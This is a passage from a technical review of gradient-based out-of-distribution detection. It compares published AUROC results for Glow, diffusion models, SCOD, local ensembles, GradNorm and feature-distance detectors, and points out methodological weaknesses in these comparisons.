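| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.860 | 0.875 |
| Glow | ImageNet32 | SVHN | 0.892 | 0.801 |
| Glow | ImageNet32 | CelebA | 0.286 | 0.300 |
| Diffusion | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.697 | 0.964 |
| Diffusion | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.901 | 0.557 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair that made the problem famous, the gradient method barely improves on the typicality test for Glow and is close to chance for the diffusion model. When the training set is CelebA, it outperforms the other methods in every comparison for both kinds of model.

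Noise may account for part of the weakness on diffusion models. These models have no exact likelihood, and computing a full lower bound on it takes about a minute per image, so Dauncey and colleagues use only the last of the 1,000 denoising steps, with one random draw of noise. Averaging five draws raised the AUROC for batches of five from 0.846 to 0.987 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but lowered it from 0.972 to 0.822 on SVHN against GTSRB. The mean over all pairings rose only from 0.879 to 0.899.

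Batches help because the detector adds the gradients of several inputs before measuring the length of the sum. Gradients of ordinary images point in different directions and largely cancel, while those of a foreign dataset may push the parameters consistently in one direction. Bergamin and colleagues give an example in which the difference is detectable only in a batch. The model is a standard Gaussian in D dimensions, and the foreign data follow the same distribution except that every coordinate is positive. A single foreign input has the same average squared gradient length as an ordinary one, D, and its likelihood is also ordinary. When two gradients are added, the average squared length is 3.3D for foreign inputs and 2D for ordinary ones. With five, it is 17.7D and 5D. Batches can be used this way only when several inputs are known to come from the same source.

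Dauncey and colleagues compared their method only with the typicality test and do not claim that it outperforms the other two gradient detectors. In a small additional test, they trained models on images of clothing and compared classifiers based on gradient norms with a method that corrects the likelihood for how much an ordinary image compressor shrinks the image. With digits as the out-of-distribution images, the gradient classifiers scored 0.979 and the corrected likelihood 0.967 using PixelCNN models, but using Glow the gradient classifiers scored only 0.819 and the corrected likelihood 0.998. The gradient method is still more general, because compressors exist for images but not for every type of data.

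### Models stopped early in training

The derivation of the gradient distance assumes that the model has converged. In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) tested whether detection requires convergence. They trained Glow for 250 epochs (passes through the training set) and applied the layer-wise score of Dauncey and colleagues to the final model and to checkpoints from earlier epochs. The table shows some results for single images.

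| Trained on | Early checkpoint | Tested against | AUROC, early | AUROC, epoch 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Epoch 10 | ImageNet32 | 0.983 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 | Epoch 100 | CelebA | 0.541 | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10 | Epoch 100 | ImageNet32 | 0.589 | 0.700 |
| GTSRB | Epoch 150 | CIFAR-10 | 0.908 | 0.922 |
| ImageNet32 | Epoch 40 | SVHN | 0.895 | 0.999 |

Montazeran and Köthe conclude that partly trained models mostly match or beat fully trained ones. The early checkpoint was better by more than 0.01 in seven of their 20 pairings of colour datasets and worse by more than 0.01 in three. The other ten differences are too small to be reliable with 1,000 test images per dataset. The comparison also favours early stopping. The chosen epoch varies between training sets and batch sizes and appears to be the one with the best result, and the best of ten checkpoints will often beat a single final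 model by luck.

Even so, a Glow model trained on SVHN for one epoch separated batches of five almost perfectly from all four other datasets, so this detector does not need the model to converge. It fits the usual length of each layer's gradient on held-out images passed through the same partly trained model, so the gradients don't have to average to zero. The formula gᵀF⁻¹g doesn't correct for the mean gradient, so a large mean distorts it. The study therefore doesn't show that this distance works before convergence.

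Montazeran and Köthe suggest that detection relies on low-level features such as colours and textures, which a model learns early. Dauncey and colleagues found that a VAE with poor samples detected single out-of-distribution images hardly better than chance (mean AUROC 0.54), and inferred that detection depends mainly on how well the model captures the data. Montazeran and Köthe's results are in tension with this conclusion, because a Glow model after one epoch also captures the data poorly but detects well. The kind of model may matter more than the quality of its samples.

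The two papers also report different results for the same experiment. For a Glow model fully trained on ImageNet32 and tested against single CIFAR-10 images, Dauncey and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.438, while Montazeran and Köthe report 0.9996. Against CelebA, the figures are 0.300 and 0.9998. ImageNet32 and CIFAR-10 both contain everyday photographs of animals and vehicles, so a nearly perfect separation is hard to attribute to what the images show. One possible cause is that the two research groups prepared the images differently.

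### Weaknesses of dataset pairs as a test

Bergamin and colleagues show how much the resizing method can affect these tests. CelebA photographs are larger than CIFAR-10 images, so one has to shrink them before a model trained on CIFAR-10 can process them. For one Glow model, the likelihood's AUROC was 0.53 when they shrank the faces with bilinear interpolation, which smooths the image, and 0.94 when they took the nearest pixel. The AUROC of the weighted gradient distance rose from 0.66 to 0.93. The faces were the same, so in the second case both scores must mostly be detecting sharpness.

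Small differences in training also affect the results. On SVHN, the weighted distance scored 0.79 with one checkpoint of a Glow model and 0.69 with another, though both checkpoints had the same test likelihood. Many of the differences between published methods are no larger than this gap.

It is also unclear whether a perfect detector should separate some pairs of datasets. Dauncey and colleagues question whether a model trained on CIFAR-10 should reject photographs from ImageNet32, since no meaningful boundary in content separates the two. Current scores have little success when the datasets are similar. Bergamin and colleagues tested models trained on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which has photographs of different objects in the same style, and every score they tried had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60. They cite a proof that no single statistic is best against every possible foreign distribution,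 so success on one pair does not guarantee success on another.

A detector can also be useless in practice despite a respectable AUROC. Bergamin and colleagues used a standard statistical procedure to choose a threshold that limits the share of false alarms among the flagged images. This worked well with a model trained on clothing, but with one trained on CIFAR-10, any limit below 20 percent led the procedure to flag only five images, all of them false alarms. The AUROC averages over every threshold, including those too lenient for practical use, while a real application depends on the few images with the most extreme scores.

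All of these experiments use images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. Dauncey and colleagues and Montazeran and Köthe both suggest language models for future tests. One argument for gradients will not apply there. The likelihood of an image depends on the coordinates used to represent it, and the gradient removes that dependence. Text consists of discrete tokens, so an invertible recoding leaves its probability unchanged and there is no such dependence to remove.

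## Out-of-distribution tests on classifiers and regression networks

The true label of a new input is usually unknown, so detectors for classifiers and regression networks use gradients of the prediction, or gradients of the loss for made-up labels. These detectors have done well on several regression networks. On classifiers, much of their success comes from the network's confidence and the size of its hidden activations, both of which the network already computes when it makes a prediction.

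### Directions the training data leave undetermined

The parameters of a large network can usually move in many directions without noticeably changing the fit to the training data. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, measure how much a prediction changes along these directions alone. Their score is

E_m = ‖g − U_m U_mᵀ g‖

where g is the query's prediction gradient and the columns of U_m are the m eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. If the parameters vary randomly, and equally in all the remaining directions, the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction, to first order.

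The distance gᵀH⁻¹g divides each squared component of the gradient by its eigenvalue. Local ensembles instead give the m directions with the largest eigenvalues a weight of zero and all others a weight of one. If the earlier line had a third parameter for a feature s that was zero in every training example, H would be diag(1, 4, 0). With m = 2, a query at t = 0, s = 1 would have a score of 1, and one at t = 10, s = 0 would have a score of 0. The second query has a distance of 26 without the third parameter, but the score does not reflect this extrapolation because the data determine the slope, if only roughly. Madras and colleagues designed the score to find predictions that the data do not determine, and they warn that a suitable m may not exist if the data determine every parameter well.

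One test of the score used four small datasets, with 20 networks trained on each from different random seeds. The correlation between the score and the spread of the 20 predictions was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for Boston house prices and for abalone, and 0.50 for diabetes, where the data seemed much noisier. The score was averaged over all 20 networks, so a single network's score may correlate less well.

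In another test they added features to the training data, each a weighted average of two existing ones. Half of the test inputs kept this relationship. In the other half, the new features had ordinary values but no longer matched the old ones. Local ensembles detected the mismatched inputs better than three nearest-neighbour methods did, for every number of added features. But the comparison did not include a Mahalanobis distance between the inputs themselves. That distance should detect the mismatched inputs easily because, like the narrow skull in the example that introduced the Mahalanobis distance, they have ordinary measurements in an odd combination.

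Madras and colleagues also used the score to choose training data. Starting from 20 labelled images, they repeatedly added the 10 highest-scoring images from a random pool of 500. Classifiers of digits and clothing trained on these images made fewer errors than those trained on randomly chosen images.

### SCOD on six problems

Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD, their low-rank version of the damped distance, on three regression and three classification problems:

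- Predicting the quality of red wines from chemical measurements, with white wines as the unfamiliar inputs.
- Predicting the angle of a rotated handwritten 2, with other angles and other digits as unfamiliar inputs.
- Estimating an aircraft's position relative to a runway from images taken on clear mornings, with clouds and later times of day as unfamiliar conditions.
- Distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s, with other digits and images of clothing as unfamiliar inputs.
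- Classifying the digits 0 to 4, with 5 to 9 and images of clothing as unfamiliar inputs.
- Classifying images from five CIFAR-10 classes, with TinyImageNet, a more varied set of photographs, as the unfamiliar data.

The baselines included local ensembles, a Laplace approximation with K-FAC, and an ensemble of five networks. The simplest baseline for classifiers was the entropy of the output, which is high when the classifier is uncertain. A regression network that outputs only a mean has no such entropy, so its simplest baseline was a constant score, which always has an AUROC of 0.5.

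| Problem | SCOD | SCOD, last layers | Local ensembles | K-FAC Laplace | Five networks | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.933 | 0.945 | 0.870 | – |
| Rotated digit | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.677 | 0.779 | 0.788 | – |
| Aircraft | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.842 | 0.994 | 1.000 | – |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Digits 0 to 4 | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.958 |
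| CIFAR-10 | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.920 | – | 0.922 |

SCOD performed very well on the regression problems and clearly beat the ensemble on two of them. This is good evidence that gradients can reveal which inputs are unfamiliar to a regression network. Sharma and colleagues did not compare SCOD with a distance between inputs or hidden activations, however, so the results do not show that gradients are necessary. White wines, for instance, might be easy to recognise from their chemical measurements alone.

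The rotated digit test is the most informative comparison between SCOD and local ensembles. Both methods used 50 eigenvectors and all 5,000 training images. Sharma and colleagues also found that the assumed prior variance had little effect, which suggests that the eigenvalues SCOD kept were far above its damping constant. If so, SCOD also mostly measures the length of the gradient outside the span of the top eigenvectors, and the gap between 0.909 and 0.677 probably comes from using eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix instead of the Hessian. They suggest that noisy estimates from small batches weakened local ensembles, but they computed the Hessian products exactly for this problem. Another possibility is that some of the largest Hessian eigenvalues were negative because training had not reached a minimum.

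On the classification problems, SCOD improved on the output entropy by at most 0.013, and on CIFAR-10 it did worse unless Sharma and colleagues restricted it to the last 15 percent of the layers. It slows down as the number of classes grows because it needs a backward pass for each network output. For the digits 0 and 1, SCOD took 1.7 milliseconds per image and the ensemble 3.3, but for the digits 0 to 4, SCOD took 6.1 and the ensemble 3.2. On CIFAR-10, SCOD took 141 milliseconds, compared with 11 for an ordinary prediction.

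The best choice of layers depended on the unfamiliar data. The CIFAR-10 network was trained on all ten classes, but SCOD used only five of them as its reference. When the other five served as unfamiliar data, using only the last linear layer worked best. When the unfamiliar data was TinyImageNet or images of house numbers, it was best to use more than the last layer but less than the whole network.

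Sharma and colleagues also tested whether SCOD could predict large errors on the aircraft task. The network was trained only on morning images, and the test images came from all times on a clear day. SCOD separated large errors from small ones almost perfectly, about as well as the ensemble.

### Saturation in confident classifiers

When a classifier's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, small changes to the weights barely change them, which shrinks many gradient scores. In the earlier logistic regression with one weight, w = 1, the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.197 at x = 1 to 0.000045 at x = 10. The gradient of the probability, p(1 − p)x, therefore shrinks even though the input is ten times as far from zero.

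SCOD has the same problem. For a two-class network, its score is the damped distance for the gradient of the logit (the output before it is converted to a probability p), multiplied by p(1 − p). With one weight w, the logit is wx and the training data scale every input's score by the same constant, so SCOD ranks inputs by p(1 − p)x².

| Quantity | x = 1 | x = 2.4 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient of the probability | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.0000002 |
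| SCOD, apart from a constant | 0.197 | 0.44 | 0.0045 |
| Squared gradient of the logit | 1 | 5.8 | 100 |

SCOD's score peaks near x = 2.4 and then falls towards zero. If the training inputs lie between −2 and 2, the query at x = 10 looks more typical than most of them.

A measure that uses Fisher information in only one direction can saturate even faster. One such measure is how much the output distribution changes when the parameters take a step in the direction that lowers its entropy most quickly. The rationale is that such a step should have little effect on familiar inputs. With the gradient of the entropy as the step, the measure equals p³(1 − p)³x⁶ in the example. It falls from 0.0076 at x = 1 to 0.00000009 at x = 10, because a nearly certain prediction has almost no entropy left to reduce.

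Using the gradient of the logit removes the factor p(1 − p). This is an obvious fix in the one-weight example, but experiments with larger classifiers are less encouraging. Madras and colleagues trained networks to predict an attribute of a celebrity's face from images in which it always matched a second attribute. In one case, every man in the training set wore glasses and no woman did. They then tried to detect images that broke this pattern, which the networks nearly always misclassified.

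| Attribute to predict | Matching attribute | Error on rule-breaking images | AUROC of low confidence | AUROC with loss gradient | AUROC with prediction gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Glasses | 98% | 0.738 | 0.770 | 0.364 |
| Male | Hat | 96% | 0.677 | 0.684 | 0.544 |
| Attractive | Glasses | 90% | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.519 |
| Attractive | Hat | 93% | 0.433 | 0.456 | 0.582 |

In the last two rows, the networks tended to be more confident about the images they got wrong than about ordinary ones. Saturation is therefore a practical problem, because selecting images with low confidence would tend to pick out ordinary images rather than errors.

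The two gradient columns are both local ensemble scores. The loss-gradient score is computed for both labels, and the smaller value is used. This equals the score for the logit's gradient multiplied by min(p, 1 − p), the amount by which the classifier falls short of full confidence. As expected, its results are within about 0.03 of those for confidence alone. The prediction gradient is presumably the gradient of the logit, because using the gradient of the probability would give scores that differ from the loss-gradient scores only by a factor between 0.5 and 1. Its mean AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing. It does slightly better than confidence on the tests where confidence fails, but much worse where confidence works.

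Local ensembles do not weight the gradient by F⁻¹, so this doesn't rule out a full gradient distance based on logits. With several classes, however, that distance includes a term that measures only the length of the features h (the activations that enter the last layer). Adding the same vector to every class's last-layer weights shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Loss gradients therefore have no component in such a direction, and F is zero there, but the gradient of a single logit does have one. With C classes and damping λ, this component adds ‖h‖²/(Cλ) to the distance, which is 1,000 for ten classes, ‖h‖² = 100 and λ = 0.01. The difference between two logits is a better quantity to differentiate because its gradient has no such component.

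### Why a large gradient can mean a familiar input

GradNorm, the detector from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, treats a large gradient as a sign of a familiar input. It differentiates the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution over the classes to the classifier's output, so the gradient measures how strongly the parameters would have to change to make the classifier undecided. If the classifier is confident about familiar images, those images require the largest change. This is compatible with the idea that familiar inputs leave a trained model little to learn, because GradNorm's loss is different from the training loss.

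The calculation is simple for the weights W of the last layer, which convert the features h into logits Wh. If p is the vector of class probabilities and q the target distribution, the gradient of the loss is

(p − q)hᵀ

Each entry multiplies one feature by the output error for one class. GradNorm adds up the absolute values of the entries, and for such a product the sum splits into two factors:

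score = (Σ_j |h_j|) · (Σ_k |p_k − 1/C|)

The left factor is the total size of the features, and the right one measures how far the output is from uniform. With ten classes, the output factor for two different targets is:

| Classifier's output | Uniform target | Predicted class as target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 for one class, 0.01 for each of the others | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 for every class | 0 | 1.8 |

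The two readings of a large gradient are compatible because changing the target reverses whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs have larger gradients. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* confirmed this reversal on real images. With the predicted class as the target, familiar images had smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

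The feature factor helps explain the overlap. According to Igoe and colleagues, the GradNorm paper showed that both factors tend to be larger for familiar images. With a uniform target, both therefore raise a familiar image's score. With the predicted class as the target, large features still raise the score, but high confidence lowers it.

GradNorm did well when it appeared in 2021. The main test applied it to a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with four sets of unfamiliar images: plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures. The paper reports the AUROC and the share of unfamiliar images that go undetected when the threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar ones, which would be 95 percent for a random score.

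| Detector | Mean AUROC | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm, last layer | 0.863 | 55% |
| GradNorm, all parameters | 0.811 | 69% |
| Energy | 0.827 | 71% |
| Highest class probability | 0.793 | 77% |
| Mahalanobis distance between features | 0.620 | 82% |

Energy here is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, with the sign chosen so that it tends to be high for familiar inputs. On a different network, DenseNet-121, GradNorm's lead over energy in AUROC was much smaller (0.881 versus 0.873), but the share of unfamiliar images it missed was still 10 percentage points lower. GradNorm detected unfamiliar images less well with gradients from all the parameters than with gradients from the last layer alone.

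### Scores that do not need gradients

Igoe and colleagues argue that such detectors work because they combine features with output probabilities, and that the gradient is unnecessary. For GradNorm's last-layer version, the formula above proves at least that no backward pass is needed, since a forward pass yields h and p, and multiplying the two factors gives exactly the same score.

They then tested whether other combinations work better. One set of experiments used every ordered pair of three small datasets (MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-10). The other used the same ImageNet network and unfamiliar images as the GradNorm paper. Their proposed detector, ExGrad, averages the size of the loss gradient over labels drawn from the classifier's output.

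| Score | Gradient needed? | Small datasets, mean AUROC | ImageNet, mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of output from uniform | No | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Energy | No | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Feature size × distance from uniform (GradNorm) | No | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| Feature size × energy | No | 0.896 | 0.879 |
| ExGrad, last layer | No | 0.925 | 0.694 |

The best score on the small datasets does not use the features. On ImageNet the features help, and feature size times energy beats GradNorm on all four sets of unfamiliar images. Igoe and colleagues raised the mean AUROC further, to 0.917, with a measure of feature size that gives large activations less influence. They acknowledge that they chose this measure using the test data, so the figure is probably too optimistic.

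ExGrad is the closest of these scores to the gradient distance, and it does badly on ImageNet. For the last layer, it equals the size of the features times 2Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k). The second factor should be larger for unfamiliar images, but the features are typically smaller, so the two partly cancel. Igoe and colleagues are unsure why ExGrad fails. Cancellation can't be the whole reason, because a version they rearranged so that both factors change in the same direction reached only 0.748.

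They also tested the idea that unfamiliar inputs have large gradients because the network must learn new features to represent them. A network could fit a single query without learning anything general, so they added the gradients of one training example per class to the query's gradient. The hypothetical step would then have to fit all of these examples. If learning new features mattered, the gradients of all layers should be more useful than those of the last layer alone. But the gradients of all layers gave a mean AUROC of 0.787, while those of the last layer gave 0.925. This is evidence against the idea, but it is not decisive, because the training examples' gradients may have outweighed the query's in the earlier layers.

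Igoe and colleagues' critique is convincing for detectors that measure the length of a last-layer gradient. It is weaker against the gradient distance, because the inverse Fisher matrix F⁻¹ makes the score depend on the gradient's direction, and none of the scores they tested use such a matrix. They accept that gradients may contain useful information, but doubt that earlier methods used any information that couldn't be obtained more easily in another way.

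### Distances between hidden features

Even with the matrix, the distance for the last layer may not need a backward pass. Suppose a regression network has one output, Gaussian noise of variance σ² and a bias in its last layer, which acts as an extra feature that always equals 1. The prediction gradient with respect to the last layer is then just the feature vector h. The true Fisher is A/σ², where A is the average of hhᵀ over the training inputs, so the gradient distance is

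σ² hᵀA⁻¹h = σ² (1 + squared Mahalanobis distance of the features from their mean)

This is the same calculation as for the straight line, with hidden features in place of t. For a classifier, the K-FAC approximation gives a similar result, but multiplies the feature distance by a factor that depends on the output.

As with clustered gradients, a single mean is a poor reference if the features form a cluster for each class. Kimin Lee and colleagues therefore proposed in 2018 to calculate a separate mean μ_c for each class, with one shared covariance matrix C_h for the spread within classes:

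score = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ C_h⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

This detector's performance depends heavily on the network. In *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested it on four CIFAR-10 classifiers. Its mean AUROC over four unfamiliar datasets was 0.963 on both ResNet18 and a wide ResNet and 0.901 on DenseNet121, but 0.409 on MobileNet-v2, worse than the 0.5 expected from chance. They expected lower results than published ones because they used the plain formula, whereas earlier work also processed the inputs and combined several layers.

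On ImageNet, the feature distance performed poorly in both papers that tested it. The GradNorm paper suggests that having 1,000 classes makes the Gaussian distributions harder to estimate. But on ResNet50, Wu and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.912 against textures and about 0.50 against the scenes of SUN and Places. Poor estimates alone may not explain such a large difference between types of image. The features may represent many scenes much as they represent ImageNet photographs, in which case a better covariance matrix would not help.

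### Using the direction of the gradient

Wu and colleagues object that detectors such as GradNorm use only the gradient's length and discard its direction. Their method in effect answers the critique by Igoe and colleagues, which they cite, because it uses gradients for a purpose that the size of the features cannot serve.

The method differentiates the energy, which needs no label. Its gradient is Σ_k p_k ∇z_k, the average of the gradients of the logits z_k, weighted by the class probabilities. When the classifier is certain, this becomes the gradient of the predicted class's logit, so saturation doesn't generally make it vanish. The method also uses energy gradients for the training examples, which avoids the mismatch between loss gradients and prediction gradients.

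The next steps resemble the calculation of a gradient distance. For most networks, Wu and colleagues subtract the mean training gradient and divide each entry by its standard deviation. They then keep only the components along a limited number of directions. For most of the CIFAR-10 networks, these are the 200 directions in which the training gradients vary most. Finding such directions would take too long for ImageNet, so they use the average gradients of its 1,000 classes instead. Wu and colleagues then apply existing detectors to the remaining components rather than to the features.

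These include the nearest-neighbour method, which measures the distance to the k-th closest training example, and ReAct, which limits unusually large activations before calculating the energy. For the detectors that need class scores, Wu and colleagues trained a small linear classifier on the shortened gradients.

The table gives mean AUROCs for ResNet50 on ImageNet. The last two columns leave out Places, for reasons explained below.

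| Detector | Features | Gradients | Features, without Places | Gradients, without Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.828 | 0.919 | 0.835 | 0.892 |
| Energy | 0.871 | 0.931 | 0.880 | 0.908 |
| ReAct | 0.933 | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.939 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.878 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, nearest class | 0.641 | 0.493 | 0.690 | 0.531 |

The Mahalanobis distance between gradients performs at chance. This result bears most directly on the gradient distance and is discouraging, although the setup differs in using energy gradients, one mean per class and only 1,000 directions. Wu and colleagues do not explain the failure, and they left the method out of their tests on other ImageNet networks.

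The other gradient results depend heavily on Places. Without it, ReAct gains almost nothing from gradients, and the nearest-neighbour method does better with features than with gradients. Three of the detectors separated Places from ImageNet perfectly or almost perfectly using ResNet50's gradients. On SUN, which also consists of scenes, the same detectors and gradients gave AUROCs of only 0.81 to 0.91, and no other network came close to perfect separation on Places. Wu and colleagues take the result as evidence of a large difference in gradient space, but it could also reflect some peculiarity of ResNet50 or of how the images were prepared.

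Results on other networks were mixed. With ReAct, gradients raised the mean AUROC from 0.888 to 0.902 on MobileNet-v2, from 0.903 to 0.912 on DenseNet121 and from 0.920 to 0.957 on a vision transformer. With the energy score, they lowered it slightly on DenseNet121. On ResNet50, the sum of the feature and gradient scores reached 0.961, better than either score alone, which suggests that gradients contain some information that the features lack.

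On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour method with gradients had the highest AUROC on all four networks, but the feature-based Mahalanobis distance was within 0.005 of it on three. On the fourth, MobileNet-v2, the gradient method scored 0.928 and the feature distance failed. Gradients also led slightly on a harder test against CIFAR-100, with 0.915 versus 0.912 for the best alternative. Both scores are far above the 0.51 to 0.60 that generative models achieved on the same pair of datasets, probably because a classifier learns to represent the objects that distinguish the two datasets.

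One of their measurements suggests that the method may discard its best evidence. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the part of the gradient outside the 200 chosen directions was on average 8 percent as long as the whole gradient for ordinary test images, and 87 percent as long for house numbers. Shortening the gradient removes exactly this part, which is roughly what SCOD and local ensembles measure. Wu and colleagues did not use it as a score because they considered it too expensive to compute. But if the chosen directions are perpendicular and have length 1, its squared length is simply

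‖G‖² − ‖G_low‖²

where G is the full gradient and G_low the shortened one. The method already computes both vectors, so the extra work would be small.

Computation time is another drawback. In Wu and colleagues' implementation, processing one image with ResNet50 took 748 milliseconds, nearly all of it for the backward pass. Finding the 200 directions for ResNet18 took 14 hours, while averaging the gradients of each class took less than a minute. Gradients may not be worth the extra time if suitable unfamiliar images are available during training. After Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network to give uncertain outputs on such images, the highest class probability alone reached an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.974 for their gradient method.
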